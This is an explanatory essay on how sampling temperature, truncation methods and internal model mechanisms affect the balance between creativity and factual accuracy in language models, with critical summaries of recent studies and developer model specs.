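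The order of temperature and truncation can change which tokens remain. If the system applies a temperature of 2 before truncating, the probabilities of the first two tokens add up to only 0.80 and the min-p threshold drops to 0.16, so both top-p and min-p keep all three tokens.

Small risks add up over a long answer. If each of 20 steps has a 2% chance of a fatal slip, about 67% of answers (0.98²⁰) will have none. That share falls to 44% at 4% per step, and to less than 2% at 2% per step over 200 steps. These figures assume that slips are independent and that the model never repairs one. Models that check their own work do repair some, so the actual failure rate should be lower.

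### Attempts to keep the variety without the errors

Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, measured how top-p affects factual errors. They had models continue a sentence, then counted the named entities (such as people and places) that did not appear in the matching Wikipedia article. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, 52.4% of the named entities were missing from the article with top-p at 0.9, compared with 39.9% with greedy decoding. But greedy decoding often got stuck repeating itself, with a repetition rate of 33%, compared with 0.2% for top-p.

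Their remedy rests on the idea that randomness does more harm late in a sentence. "Samuel Witwer's father is" commits the model to nothing false, but the words that complete the sentence might. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore shrinks p as each sentence goes on:

p at token t = max(ω, p × λ^(t − 1))

With a starting p of 0.9, a decay factor λ of 0.9 and a floor ω of 0.3, p falls from 0.9 at the first token to 0.59 at the fifth and 0.3 from the twelfth onwards, then returns to 0.9 when a new sentence starts. This cut the share of unsupported names to 42.1%, with a repetition rate of 7.1%. It also reduced diversity, measured by distinct four-word sequences, from 0.88 to 0.55, but this was still a better trade-off than simply lowering p. A larger model with 530 billion parameters had an even lower share of unsupported names, 33.3%, with ordinary top-p.

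*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p because top-p keeps too many poor candidates at high temperatures. In one example, the model has to complete a sentence saying that a rainbow results from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. It gives "light" a probability of 98.3% at temperature 1 but only 34.4% at temperature 3. Top-p raises this only to 38.2%, because it keeps "water" and many other poor candidates. Min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight", which raises "light" to 80.9%. When a story could continue in many ways, min-p keeps more words.

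On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model Mistral 7B scored 18.4% with min-p at a temperature of 1.5, compared with 0.7% with top-p and zero with plain sampling. At a temperature of 0.7, it scored 35.2% with min-p and 36.1% with top-p, so lowering the temperature was the better choice for anyone who only wanted correct answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate science questions, the score at a temperature of 2 was still 26% with min-p but fell to 6% with plain sampling. The min-p score is close to the 25% expected from guessing among GPQA's four options.

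The paper also reported that people preferred stories written with min-p. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reexamined the ratings and found that the original analysis had left out those for plain sampling, a third of the total. They ran 12 comparisons of min-p with plain sampling and top-p, covering quality and diversity at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five, but in only one after they corrected for multiple tests. They also tested each method on GSM8K with the same number of settings, and min-p had no consistent advantage. Nguyen and colleagues responded by adding the missing ratings and running a new human study. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, min-p led in that study only under conditions that produced lower scores than other settings could achieve.

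*p-less Sampling* (Tan, Wu and Howard, 2025) removes the setting that a user has to choose. Its threshold is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is the chance that two independent draws would give the same token. In the example, the threshold is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, so only the top token stays. At a temperature of 2, it drops to 0.39, which still excludes the second token at 0.28.

P-less protects accuracy well at high temperatures. On GSM8K, Mistral 7B's accuracy with top-p fell from 56.9% at temperature 1 to 0.2% at temperature 2, while with p-less it fell only from 57.5% to 53.7%. A small reasoning model that Tan and colleagues tested scored 89.2% with p-less at temperature 2, compared with 0.2% with top-p. However, Mistral 7B scored 57.6% with greedy decoding, so p-less did no better than the least random method.

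### Why more randomness adds little useful variety

Tan and colleagues also measured diversity on QASC, a science quiz, by how little the text repeated itself. With p-less, diversity was 0.63 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.64 at 2, so the method protected accuracy largely by cancelling the effect of temperature. Top-p reached a diversity of 1.00 at temperature 2, but gibberish can also score high on this measure, and the accuracy of the three models in the study fell to between 2% and 19%.

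Some arithmetic shows where the gibberish comes from. Suppose 50 tokens out of a vocabulary of 50,000 would make sense at some point in a sentence. The model divides 99% of its probability equally among those 50 and spreads the remaining 1% over the other 49,950. Raising the temperature then has this effect:

| Temperature | Chance of a senseless token |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 1.2 | 6% |
| 1.5 | 32% |
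| 2 | 76% |

Each senseless token is still very unlikely, but there are so many of them that their combined probability exceeds that of the sensible tokens. The higher temperature adds no useful variety, because the 50 sensible tokens were already equally likely.

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, separate the two effects. Precision is the share of a model's output that is acceptable, and recall is the share of all acceptable output that the model covers. They prove that

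precision ≤ s × e^(ZL/T)

where s is the share of all possible token sequences that are acceptable, L is the length of the text and Z is the largest gap between the model's raw scores for two tokens. A similar limit applies to recall. Since s is tiny for any text of reasonable length, precision and recall must both collapse at high enough temperatures. At ordinary temperatures the formula says little. If 0.1% of tokens were acceptable at each step and Z were 30, it would rule nothing out until the temperature passed about 4.3.

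Verine and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 models on 165 programming problems at temperatures from 0.2 to 2. They used the success rate of a single attempt as a proxy for precision, and the extra share of problems the model solved when given 100 attempts as a proxy for recall. Lowering the temperature usually raised precision and reduced recall, but raising it improved recall little, if at all, before recall fell.

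A moderate increase in temperature can help when a model underrates some good options. To test this, Verine and colleagues trained a model to write multiplications from data in which some numbers were too rare. As temperature rose, recall first increased because the neglected numbers appeared more often, then dropped to zero. They conclude that a model has to learn broad coverage in training before adjusting the temperature can help much.

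### Stories and chains of reasoning

A story can usually accommodate an unexpected word. If a character's sword glows green instead of silver, the next paragraph can explain why. A chain of reasoning has fewer acceptable continuations, and an early mistake carries into later steps. Tan and colleagues give an example from a run with min-p sampling at temperature 2. In the problem, Brian has 20 video games and loses 5 before someone compares his collection with Bobby's. The model added the 5 instead of subtracting it and answered 70 instead of 40, though the rest of its arithmetic was correct.

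Nguyen and colleagues' results seem to show this difference clearly, but the comparison is unfair because a 70-billion-parameter model wrote the stories and a 7-billion-parameter model did the maths. People rated stories written with min-p at 8.0 out of 10 at temperatures of 1 and 2, and at 7.6 at temperature 3. Accuracy on school maths with the same sampler fell from 31% to 6% and then to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues also note that the story study applied temperature after truncation, which has a gentler effect than applying it before.

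Tan and colleagues tested the same model on maths and story writing, and a higher temperature harmed the stories more. When they raised the temperature from 1 to 1.5 with top-p sampling, Llama 2 7B's maths accuracy fell only from 25.1% to 23.8%, while the share of automated comparisons its stories won against ordinary ones fell from 62% to 4%. This is probably because stories are longer, which leaves more chances for nonsense to appear. Many different words can make sense in a story, but senseless ones harm it as much as they harm any other text.

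### Temperature and accuracy on recent models

Measurements from 2026 mostly find that temperature has little effect on factual accuracy within the usual range of 0 to 1. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 1 on 1,094 questions about obscure facts, using four open models including GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 4 31B. The main score changed by at most 0.46 percentage points. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of hallucination over several turns of conversation, also found a negligible effect. It notes that GPT models did not let users set the temperature, and that Google strongly recommended leaving Gemini 3 at 1.0 because lower values could cause looping or weaker reasoning.

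A temperature of zero is not always the safest choice. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, and about 40% were most accurate at a temperature above zero. For most models, a temperature of zero could increase the rate of made-up answers. Tuning the temperature brought only modest gains, however, and choosing a better model helped more.

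Greedy decoding can trap a reasoning model in a loop. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the temperature from zero to 0.6 reduced looping in a heavily compressed version of Qwen3-32B from 28.8% to 18.0% of answers and raised its accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0%. Compression probably made the looping worse. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) did not focus on extreme compression but found a similar pattern in a GPT-OSS model, which did better on mechanics problems at higher temperatures when it reasoned at length. Two Gemma 4 models hardly changed, and the other models, which answered without reasoning, got worse.

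Small differences in accuracy between temperatures are easy to overinterpret. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy on maths problems peaked at moderate temperatures, with 32.1% at 0.4 and 0.7 against 31.4% at zero, which is the difference between 50 and 49 correct answers out of 156.

Some models become much less accurate at temperatures above 1. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) ran 13 fairly small open models on two tests at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. On MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten options per question, six models lost between 17 and 38 points as the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, and the other seven lost at most 10. The six included Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 release, so newer models can still have this problem. Training after the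 base model also makes a difference. Llama 3.1 8B lost 38 points, while Hermes 3, which starts from the same base model, lost 19.

In the fragile models, the share of replies that hit the length limit or never gave an answer rose by 26 to 78 points, while the share that gave a wrong answer stayed flat or fell. In an audited sample of Llama 3.1's cut-off replies at temperature 1.3, all had degenerated into nonsense. The best truncation sampling method brought each fragile model back to within six points of its accuracy at 0.7. For robust models at 0.7 and 1.0, no truncation method improved on plain sampling by more than 3.3 points. La Rosa used only 50 questions per test, so the true gain could be as large as 9 points.

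Raising the temperature makes a model pick unlikely words more often. Within the usual range, this pushes the model only weakly toward novelty. At higher temperatures, it produces broken text more often than original but mistaken theories.

### How voting and checking can turn diversity into accuracy

Random variation is more useful when a system draws many answers and then selects one. A common measure is pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability P, then

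pass@K = 1 − (1 − P)^K

Suppose greedy decoding gets a certain question wrong, while sampling at a moderate temperature gets it right 10% of the time. Repeating greedy decoding gives the same wrong answer every time, but twenty sampled attempts have a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, of including at least one correct answer.

In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured how P changes with temperature for individual questions. They tested four models on programming, maths and questions about what characters in a story believe, typically drawing 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Nearly every question followed one of two patterns as temperature rose. Either the model was always right at zero and then got worse, or it was always wrong at zero, improved to a single peak and then got worse. Randomness can only reduce accuracy on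 the first kind of question, but without it, repeated attempts at the second kind never produce a correct answer.

A model answers different questions best at different temperatures, so spreading the attempts over several temperatures seems sensible. The best possible mix that Orly and colleagues found beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of K. Choosing a single temperature to suit the number of attempts recovered much of that gain, so mixtures are rarely worth the trouble.

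Pass@K relies on something that can recognise the correct answer, such as a set of tests for a program or a proof checker. Self-consistency doesn't need a checker, because it samples several chains of reasoning and takes the most common answer. Suppose the right answer comes up 40% of the time and six wrong answers come up 10% of the time each. One sample is right 40% of the time, but a vote among 50 is right more than 99% of the time, because the wrong votes are split among six answers. The base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested on school maths were similar, in that the correct answer won by a weak plurality.

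Voting fails when the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one. If the right answer comes up 10% of the time and one wrong answer 60% of the time, a vote among 50 samples will almost certainly choose the wrong one. A perfect checker would find a right answer among those 50 samples 99.5% of the time. Voting therefore discards rare correct ideas along with rare mistakes.

A checker that makes mistakes changes how much randomness is worthwhile. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also 5% of wrong ones, and the system returns the first answer that passes. If 10% of the samples are correct, the returned answer is right 69% of the time. If a higher temperature lowers the share of correct samples to 2%, the returned answer is right only 29% of the time. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that the system finds an answer that passes, but not that this answer is correct.

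### Can a model cover everything valid and nothing else?

Several theorems address whether a trade-off between breadth and validity is unavoidable in principle. These theorems derive the trade-off from stated assumptions, unlike the fixed-sum equation of Mohsin and colleagues. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) treat a "language" as an infinite set of valid strings, which could stand for all true statements. The learner is given a list of candidate languages but not told which one is real. It receives more and more random examples from the real language and has to produce new strings.

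A model is consistent if, as it sees more examples, the chance that it can produce an invalid or already-seen string goes to zero. It has breadth if the chance that it can produce every valid string it hasn't seen goes to one. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that no token-by-token generator can achieve both if the list of candidate languages is "non-identifiable", meaning that no method can always work out the real language from valid examples alone. Most interesting lists are non-identifiable.

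Suppose the valid strings are either all the whole numbers or all but one. If 17 has not come up after a million examples, it may be invalid or just rare. A model that includes every unseen number will be wrong forever if 17 is the exception. A model that leaves out the smallest unseen number will eventually be exactly right if there is an exception, but if there is none, it will always leave out a valid number.

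The proof generalizes this problem by supposing that a model could produce exactly the unseen valid strings. Someone could then test any string by checking whether the model can produce it, and those tests would reveal which language was real, which is impossible for a non-identifiable list. This argument requires a mechanical way to check whether a model can produce a given string. Kalavasis and colleagues show that one exists for any model that writes token by token, using a finite amount of computation for each token.

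The definitions are strict. In the whole-number example, a model fails breadth if it leaves out a single valid number. It fails consistency if it has even a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing a false sentence, so any model that samples without truncation fails, because it gives some probability to every sentence. The theorem also concerns coverage of an infinite set, so it doesn't imply that a model must become less accurate on a particular question when asked for a more original answer.

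Later work measures how much breadth a valid generator can keep. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) describes a method that eventually produces only valid strings and still covers half of the real language, counting along a fixed ordering of its strings. No method can guarantee more than half, because an adversary takes turns with the generator and presents examples that the generator can't repeat. The adversary can use up about half of the strings this way, even if the language is known in advance. Requiring validity therefore sacrifices essentially no breadth by this measure.

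But averages can hide large gaps. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, require good coverage in every sufficiently large region of the language, so that a model can't make up for neglecting one topic by covering another thoroughly. For some lists of candidate languages, the best coverage that can be guaranteed under this requirement is zero. When strings have positions in two or more dimensions, as they do when software represents text by several numbers, there may be no single best generator, because doing as well as possible for one candidate language can require doing worse for another.

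These results assume that the learner sees only valid examples. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if it also sees invalid strings, labelled as invalid, it can achieve both consistency and breadth for any countable list of candidates. In the whole-number example, the learner would eventually see 17 labelled as invalid and could then safely produce everything else. They suggest that real models could get similar information from feedback on false outputs after the main training.

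## Whether creativity and false statements share a mechanism inside models

Temperature and truncation act on a model's word probabilities after the model has computed them. Novelty and error may also be linked inside the computation itself. If a model uses the same internal parts to write an inventive story and to make up a fact, anything that engages those parts could cause errors even at a temperature of zero.

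In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Neta Glazer and colleagues test for a shared mechanism by altering two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, while they run. Weakening some of the parts that help with story writing made the models better at trivia. The researchers conclude that the trade-off between creativity and accuracy is a structural property of how these models represent and generate text. Their experiments are better evidence for a shared mechanism than for that conclusion.

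### Ablation and steering

For each token, a model of this kind keeps a list of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer adds its output to these numbers. Its attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and its MLP block transforms the information at the current token. After the last layer, the model turns the numbers into probabilities for the next token.

Ablation removes one component's contribution to see what depended on it. Replacing the contribution with zeros can break later layers that normally receive some input from it, so Glazer and colleagues use mean ablation, which replaces it with the component's average. Suppose a component adds 5 on average, 9 when the text is a fairy tale and 4 when it is a recipe. Mean ablation makes it add 5 every time. Later layers still receive a typical input, but they lose the component's information about the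 particular text.

Steering adds something instead. Researchers run the model on two sets of prompts, such as creative and ordinary ones, average the residual stream over the replies to each set, and subtract one average from the other. This gives a direction, v, and they add a multiple of it at every token the model generates:

new activation = old activation + α × v

A positive α pushes the model towards the creative replies and a negative one pushes it away from them.

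### Trivia scores without the creative components

Glazer and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that creative writing depends on by ablating one attention head or one quarter of an MLP block at a time. They used quarters because ablating a whole block damaged the model too much. They measured how far each ablation lowered creativity scores on two tasks. In the first, the model receives three words, such as "petrol", "diesel" and "pump", and writes a story of at most five sentences that should avoid the obvious plot. The score, called surprise, is the average change in meaning from one sentence to the next. In the second, CS4, the model revises a story to meet between 7 and 39 constraints, and GPT-4 judges the result. The researchers averaged each component's rank on the two tasks and kept the top ten in each model.

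They then ablated each of the ten in turn while the model answered 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, and 2,000 from Natural Questions, which collects real search-engine queries. Several of these ablations raised accuracy on both. As a control, they ablated 200 randomly chosen components, and the gains they highlight are well above the upper end of the range those produced. The gains didn't come from shorter answers, because answer lengths hardly changed. Ablation also didn't noticeably damage the models' general ability to predict text.

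However, the study highlights only the components that beat the control and doesn't give an average for all ten. It lists corrected answers for four components in Llama and five in Qwen, so perhaps half of each top ten had a clear effect. That is too many to be luck, since if the ten were no different from random components, there would be only about a 5% chance that even one beat all 200 controls. Ablating the rest made stories less creative without a clear gain in accuracy, which suggests that a good part of these models' creativity doesn't make them less accurate.

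The errors that ablation corrected seem to come from strong associations rather than too much imagination. Qwen's first answer to where the 2006 football World Cup took place was Italy, which won the tournament. After ablation, its answer was Germany. Its answer to which character Ralph Fiennes played in *Schindler's List* changed from Oskar Schindler to Amon Göth. Both wrong answers were names closely connected to the question. A component that helps a story move from one idea to a related one might plausibly also lead a model to replace a correct fact with a related but wrong one.

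At least one correction changed the format of an answer rather than removing a false statement. Asked for the decade in which the New Model Army was founded, Qwen gave the right year, "1645", before ablation and "1640s" after it, but only "1640s" matches the benchmark's format. The World Cup correction appears under three different Qwen components, which suggests that Italy and Germany were almost tied and that many small changes could have changed the answer.

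### How closely the two directions align

For the steering test, the researchers asked for a creative story and a plain story from each of 50 sets of three words, and took the difference between the two as the creativity direction. The strongest push in that direction lowered TriviaQA accuracy from 50.2% to 44.0% in one model and from 45.0% to 33.8% in the other. The strongest push in the opposite direction raised accuracy to 54.2% and 50.0%, and made the stories about a quarter less surprising.

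The strongest steering towards creativity made stories only 12% more surprising in one model and 5% in the other. At three quarters of that strength, both models' stories were slightly *less* surprising than without steering, though accuracy had already fallen by about 3 and 7 points respectively. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from general damage to the model. The study has no comparison with steering in a random direction, which would have helped to measure this damage. But damage can't explain why steering away from creativity improved accuracy.

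Glazer and colleagues also built a hallucination direction by asking each model 500 TriviaQA questions and subtracting the average activation for right answers from the average for wrong ones. Its cosine similarity with the creativity direction was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama, on a scale where 1 means identical directions, 0 means directions at right angles and −1 means opposite directions.

As a control, they built a direction for positive against negative sentiment from film reviews. Its similarity to the creativity direction was −0.07 in Llama but −0.46 in Qwen, and its similarity to the hallucination direction was −0.13 and −0.39. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions should be almost at right angles, so the Qwen figures are a warning that directions built this way can share something irrelevant. Sentiment itself isn't the explanation for the main result.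 Removing the sentiment component from both of Qwen's directions leaves a similarity of

(0.74 − 0.46 × 0.39) / √((1 − 0.46²)(1 − 0.39²)) ≈ 0.69

Another shared feature, unfamiliarity, could still matter. The right and wrong answers come from different questions, and models tend to fail on the obscure ones, so the hallucination direction may partly represent unfamiliar subject matter. A prompt that rules out the obvious plot also pushes the model toward unfamiliar material.

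### Permission to invent

The shared direction might also encode something like whether making things up is acceptable. A model that learns from both novels and encyclopedias needs some way to track which kind of text it is writing, because invention is appropriate only in the novels. If steering switches on the fiction signal during a quiz, the model will invent answers. That would show what happens when the signal is on at the wrong time, but not how often this happens without steering.

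Two further tests suggest that the direction does more than permit false statements. The Alternative Uses Test asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, and the Divergent Association Task asks for ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible. Steering towards creativity raised Llama's score on the first from 19.3 to 28.6 and Qwen's score on the second from 68.1 to 73.7. Steering along a matching factuality direction lowered Qwen's noun score to 60.7. A list of nouns can't be false, so permission to state falsehoods would not help with it. A general shift away from typical associations would fit these results better, though it fits the errors about Schindler and the World Cup less well.

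Even if creativity and false statements share a component inside a model, users don't have to trade creativity for accuracy. Suppose that ablating a certain attention head makes a model better at trivia and worse at stories. Anyone who has to choose one setting for all uses faces a trade-off, but software that ablates the head only for factual questions would get the better result on both. Glazer and colleagues similarly propose models that route creative and factual requests differently, or that use the framing of a request to keep the two apart. If that works, the trade-off comes from current designs and how people use them.

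A task that needs originality and accuracy in the same answer, such as proposing an explanation for a strange laboratory result, is harder to separate in this way. The study didn't test such tasks, and its measures of creativity rely heavily on surprise in fiction.

### Methods that reduce hallucination

*Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (Banerjee, Wangsajaya et al., 2025) tests three methods for reducing hallucination and finds that each affects creativity differently. If creativity and hallucination were inseparable, all three methods should have reduced creativity, which is roughly what the team expected.

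- In chain-of-verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions that would check the draft, answers them and then revises.
- Contrastive layer decoding subtracts an early layer's scores for the next word from the final layer's, to favour words that gain support as the model works. Suppose an early layer gives Sydney 5 and Canberra 3 as the capital of Australia, and the final layer gives them 7 and 6. Sydney leads in both layers, but Canberra gained 3 and Sydney only 2, so the method picks Canberra.
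- Retrieval finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt.

The researchers measured divergent creativity, the ability to produce different ideas, on programming problems and CS4 stories. Chain-of-verification tended to raise it. On programming, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model improved by up to 12.5% and two larger models by 2–4%, while Mistral 7B's results ranged from a small loss to a small gain. On stories, all three models tested improved by 2–8%. Contrastive decoding lowered story diversity by 2–8% and usually lowered the programming score slightly. Retrieval, which they tried only on programming, had no consistent effect, perhaps because the documents were coding tutorials that had little to do with the problems.

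These results count against a simple rule that less hallucination means less creativity, but they don't show that chain-of-verification improves both. Banerjee and colleagues measured creativity but relied on earlier work for the claim that the methods reduce hallucination. Their programming score is the share of a program's techniques that don't appear in about 30 human solutions, so a program with one such technique out of four scores 0.25 even if it crashes. A separate score for correct programs that obeyed the constraints hardly changed under any of the methods. The study also didn't test the steps separately, so writing a second draft may produce the gains even without the verification questions.

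### Where creativity sits in the network

Banerjee and colleagues suspected that contrastive decoding suppresses early layers that creativity needs. They trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether its program would be divergent, and early layers gave the best predictions. When they boosted the five most predictive layers and suppressed the five least predictive, divergent creativity rose in Llama and Qwen-Coder without lowering the score that requires correct programs. This suggests that creativity and correctness do not always trade off.

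He, Zhang and Cheng (2025), in *Shakespearean Sparks*, also looked at layers, in four Llama models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They made each model stop at a chosen layer and answer each trivia question 50 times. Every question had at least three accepted answers. They defined hallucination as the share of wrong answers and creativity as the number of distinct kinds of correct answer. The two tended to rise together across layers, at a higher temperature and in larger models.

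This definition of creativity at least requires the answers to be true, but it can reward small differences. When the question is what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, "nothing happens" and "they pass through you" count as two kinds of answer, though they make much the same claim. The study also finds the best balance between creativity and accuracy at layer 4 of 40 in the largest model, but at layer 30 of 32 in Llama 3 8B. It weights the two equally, so someone who cared more about accuracy could easily prefer a different layer.

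There is little agreement about which layers of a model creativity comes from. The components for which Glazer and colleagues list corrected answers are in layers 10 to 17, near the middle of both models. In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) found that changing roughly the last half of the layers was enough to produce their full effect on the noun task. The studies used different models and measured different things, including unusual programming techniques, varied correct answers, surprising stories and unrelated nouns. A single mechanism is unlikely to produce all of these, and a link between one of them and hallucination may not extend to the rest.

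### Originality, usefulness and exam scores

Schapiro and colleagues changed some of the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, in six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models short creative prompts, such as "Surprise me", and ordinary ones, such as "Be precise". They scored each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the signals passing through it, then scaled up the weights that ranked highly on the creative prompts but not on the ordinary ones.

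In one study, 720 human raters judged the altered models' suggested uses for everyday objects to be more original (by 0.36 standard deviations on average) and more surprising (by 0.43), but less useful. One altered model proposed turning a book into a giant marimba by hollowing out the pages and gluing in strips of wood. Raters found this very original and surprising, but less useful than the average suggestion.

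Originality and usefulness were also negatively correlated (−0.49) in the unaltered models' suggestions. Schapiro and colleagues therefore see the loss of usefulness as a predictable consequence of novelty. They also combined all three ratings to test whether their method gave better trade-offs than the unaltered models. The combined score was 15% higher with their method, but the difference was not statistically significant.

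A book marimba is an impractical idea rather than a false statement, so these ratings provide little evidence about hallucination. More direct evidence comes from a separate test of 500 questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU, on which the altered models scored 3.1 points lower on average. The researchers then tried to protect factual knowledge by not changing weights that were also important for exam questions. This halved the number of weights they changed, but accuracy fell by a further 0.7 points. They conclude that divergent thinking and factual reasoning can't be separated in the weights.

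One failed attempt at separation is limited evidence for that conclusion. The researchers chose the scaling strength that worked best on the noun task, without regard to exam scores, so weaker scaling might lower those scores less. They also don't report what happens to exam scores when they scale up the same number of random weights. Their method may also have protected the wrong weights, because a weight can carry a strong signal without being necessary for the task. Schapiro and colleagues acknowledge that the entanglement could be an artefact of how they measured importance.

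### Larger models and stricter fact-checking

None of the experiments on models' internal parts used a 2026 frontier model, so the evidence for those models comes from their outputs. Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) built CREATE, a benchmark of 931 questions in which a model must give as many connections as possible between two things. In one question, the model must connect the racing driver Sebastian Vettel to a partner of Kelly Piquet. A possible answer is that Vettel drove for Toro Rosso, as did Max Verstappen, who is Piquet's partner.

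The benchmark comes close to testing novelty and truth in the same answer. It gives each connection 1 to 5 points for specificity, so sharing a small team scores higher than sharing a nationality. It then multiplies the points by how different the connection is from those already counted, and gives later connections slightly less weight. Suppose a model finds one connection worth 4 points and another worth 3 that is half different from the first. With a weight of 0.9 on the second, the total is 4 + 0.9 × 3 × 0.5 = 5.35.

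Wadhwa and colleagues calculated this score for all the connections that each model gave, and again after removing any connection with a false link:

| Model | All connections | Only fully true ones | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.3 | 13.4 | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.7 | 10.4 | 44% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16.9 | 9.1 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.1 | 10.0 | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.9 | 8.7 | 37% |
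| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 9.6 | 5.5 | 42% |

The researchers describe this as models trading factuality for utility, but the drop in each row would occur even if creativity and accuracy were unrelated, because removing items from a list can never raise a score that adds up their value. The differences between rows are more informative. The open model gpt-oss-120b beats Claude Opus 4.7 when false links count but loses to it when they don't, so some of its apparent creativity came from making things up. Still, the ranking is mostly the same in both columns, with Sonnet 4.6 first and OLMo last, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed trade-off between creativity and truth across models.

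Small error rates compound across the links in a connection, as they do over a long answer. By the benchmark's own check, 86% of GPT-5's individual links were true. At that rate, a connection with three links would be entirely true only about 64% of the time (0.86³), and about 62% of GPT-5's connections were. Longer, more roundabout connections may be more original, but they contain more links that could be false.

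The check probably exaggerates how much accuracy falls as novelty rises. It uses gpt-oss-120b as a judge, and when one of the researchers checked 346 links by hand, they found that the judge had rejected 23% of the true ones. It made the most mistakes on obscure people and facts. For example, it rejected a link between the musicians Rick McPhail and Thees Uhlmann because it found no evidence that McPhail existed as a musician. A strict filter with gaps in its knowledge will reject some of the most original true answers.

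A model's own caution can have a similar effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than the other leading models, partly because it tended to withhold connections that might be false. This caution seems to have kept it from giving some true connections as well, since it scored below its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, even when only fully true connections counted.

The case for a trade-off is therefore strongest in open models with at most 14 billion parameters, when someone applies one change to everything the model does. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, some of the same components probably contribute to both surprising stories and wrong answers. But the layer-boosting experiment raised one kind of creativity without lowering correctness, and nobody in these studies measured the smallest loss of accuracy that a given gain in originality requires. The CREATE results can't show whether the mechanism exists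 in frontier models, but they suggest that a stronger model can offer more unusual connections that are also true.

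## Instructions to be original and their effect on correctness

Any user can ask a model for an original answer, since this requires no access to its internals. The effect on accuracy depends first on how the model interprets the request.

### Four readings of one request

Suppose someone asks for an original answer to why leaves turn red in autumn. The usual answer is that the tree breaks down its green chlorophyll and makes red pigments, probably to shield the leaf from strong light while it recovers the leaf's nutrients. The word "original" could be a request for any of these:

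- A new fact. The model could add that yellow leaves work differently, because the yellow pigment is there all summer and the green hides it.
- A new angle. The model could say that the tree is closing its shop for the winter, and puts up a red blind to keep the sun off while it carries the stock inside.
- A less common option. The model could offer the hypothesis that red leaves warn off insects looking for somewhere to lay their eggs. Some biologists defend this idea, but it has less support.
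- Permission to invent. The model could write a folk tale about a maple that blushed at a rude joke.

Only the insect hypothesis competes with the best-supported answer, and the model can stay accurate by calling it a minority view. The folk tale is false, but nobody will mistake it for biology. The harmful reply is an invented explanation that sounds like a textbook, such as the claim that trees draw iron into their leaves, where it rusts.

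Many requests have a factual part and a part where invention is welcome. Someone who asks for a funny poem about a painkiller's daily limit wants original rhymes and the same number that is on the packet. A model should state plainly whatever the reader might believe or act on, and be inventive with the rest. If it is unclear whether the user wants the facts invented too, the model should keep them accurate, because the user can ask again after a dull reply but may never notice an invented fact.

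### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), defaults for tone and style can shift with the context of a conversation, but truthfulness and objectivity are stronger defaults. They change only on explicit instruction and "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". By that rule, "be original" allows a change in style but not a departure from the facts, while "write a folk tale" or "argue against the experts" is explicit enough to allow more.

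The ranking was similar in the February 2025 version, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz outlined in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. "Be creative" was a weak default, and "Do not lie" and "Don't be sycophantic" were stronger ones, but "Express uncertainty" was also weak. A request for a bold style could therefore lead a model to drop the words "this is a minority view" from the insect hypothesis without being explicitly told to, leaving the reader overconfident.

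OpenAI has revised the document several times since then, including in August and October 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that the August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The October update, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganised the guidance around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reads the new version as saying that a model given an ambiguous request should cover the possible meanings if it can, and ask if it needs to. A short reply about autumn leaves could easily include both the yellow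 pigment and the red blind.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Fortune (2026) describes it as centred on helpfulness, with a few hard constraints, such as never giving meaningful help with bioweapons. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules. Anthropic's approach presumably leaves more to the model's judgement when a user asks for something original.

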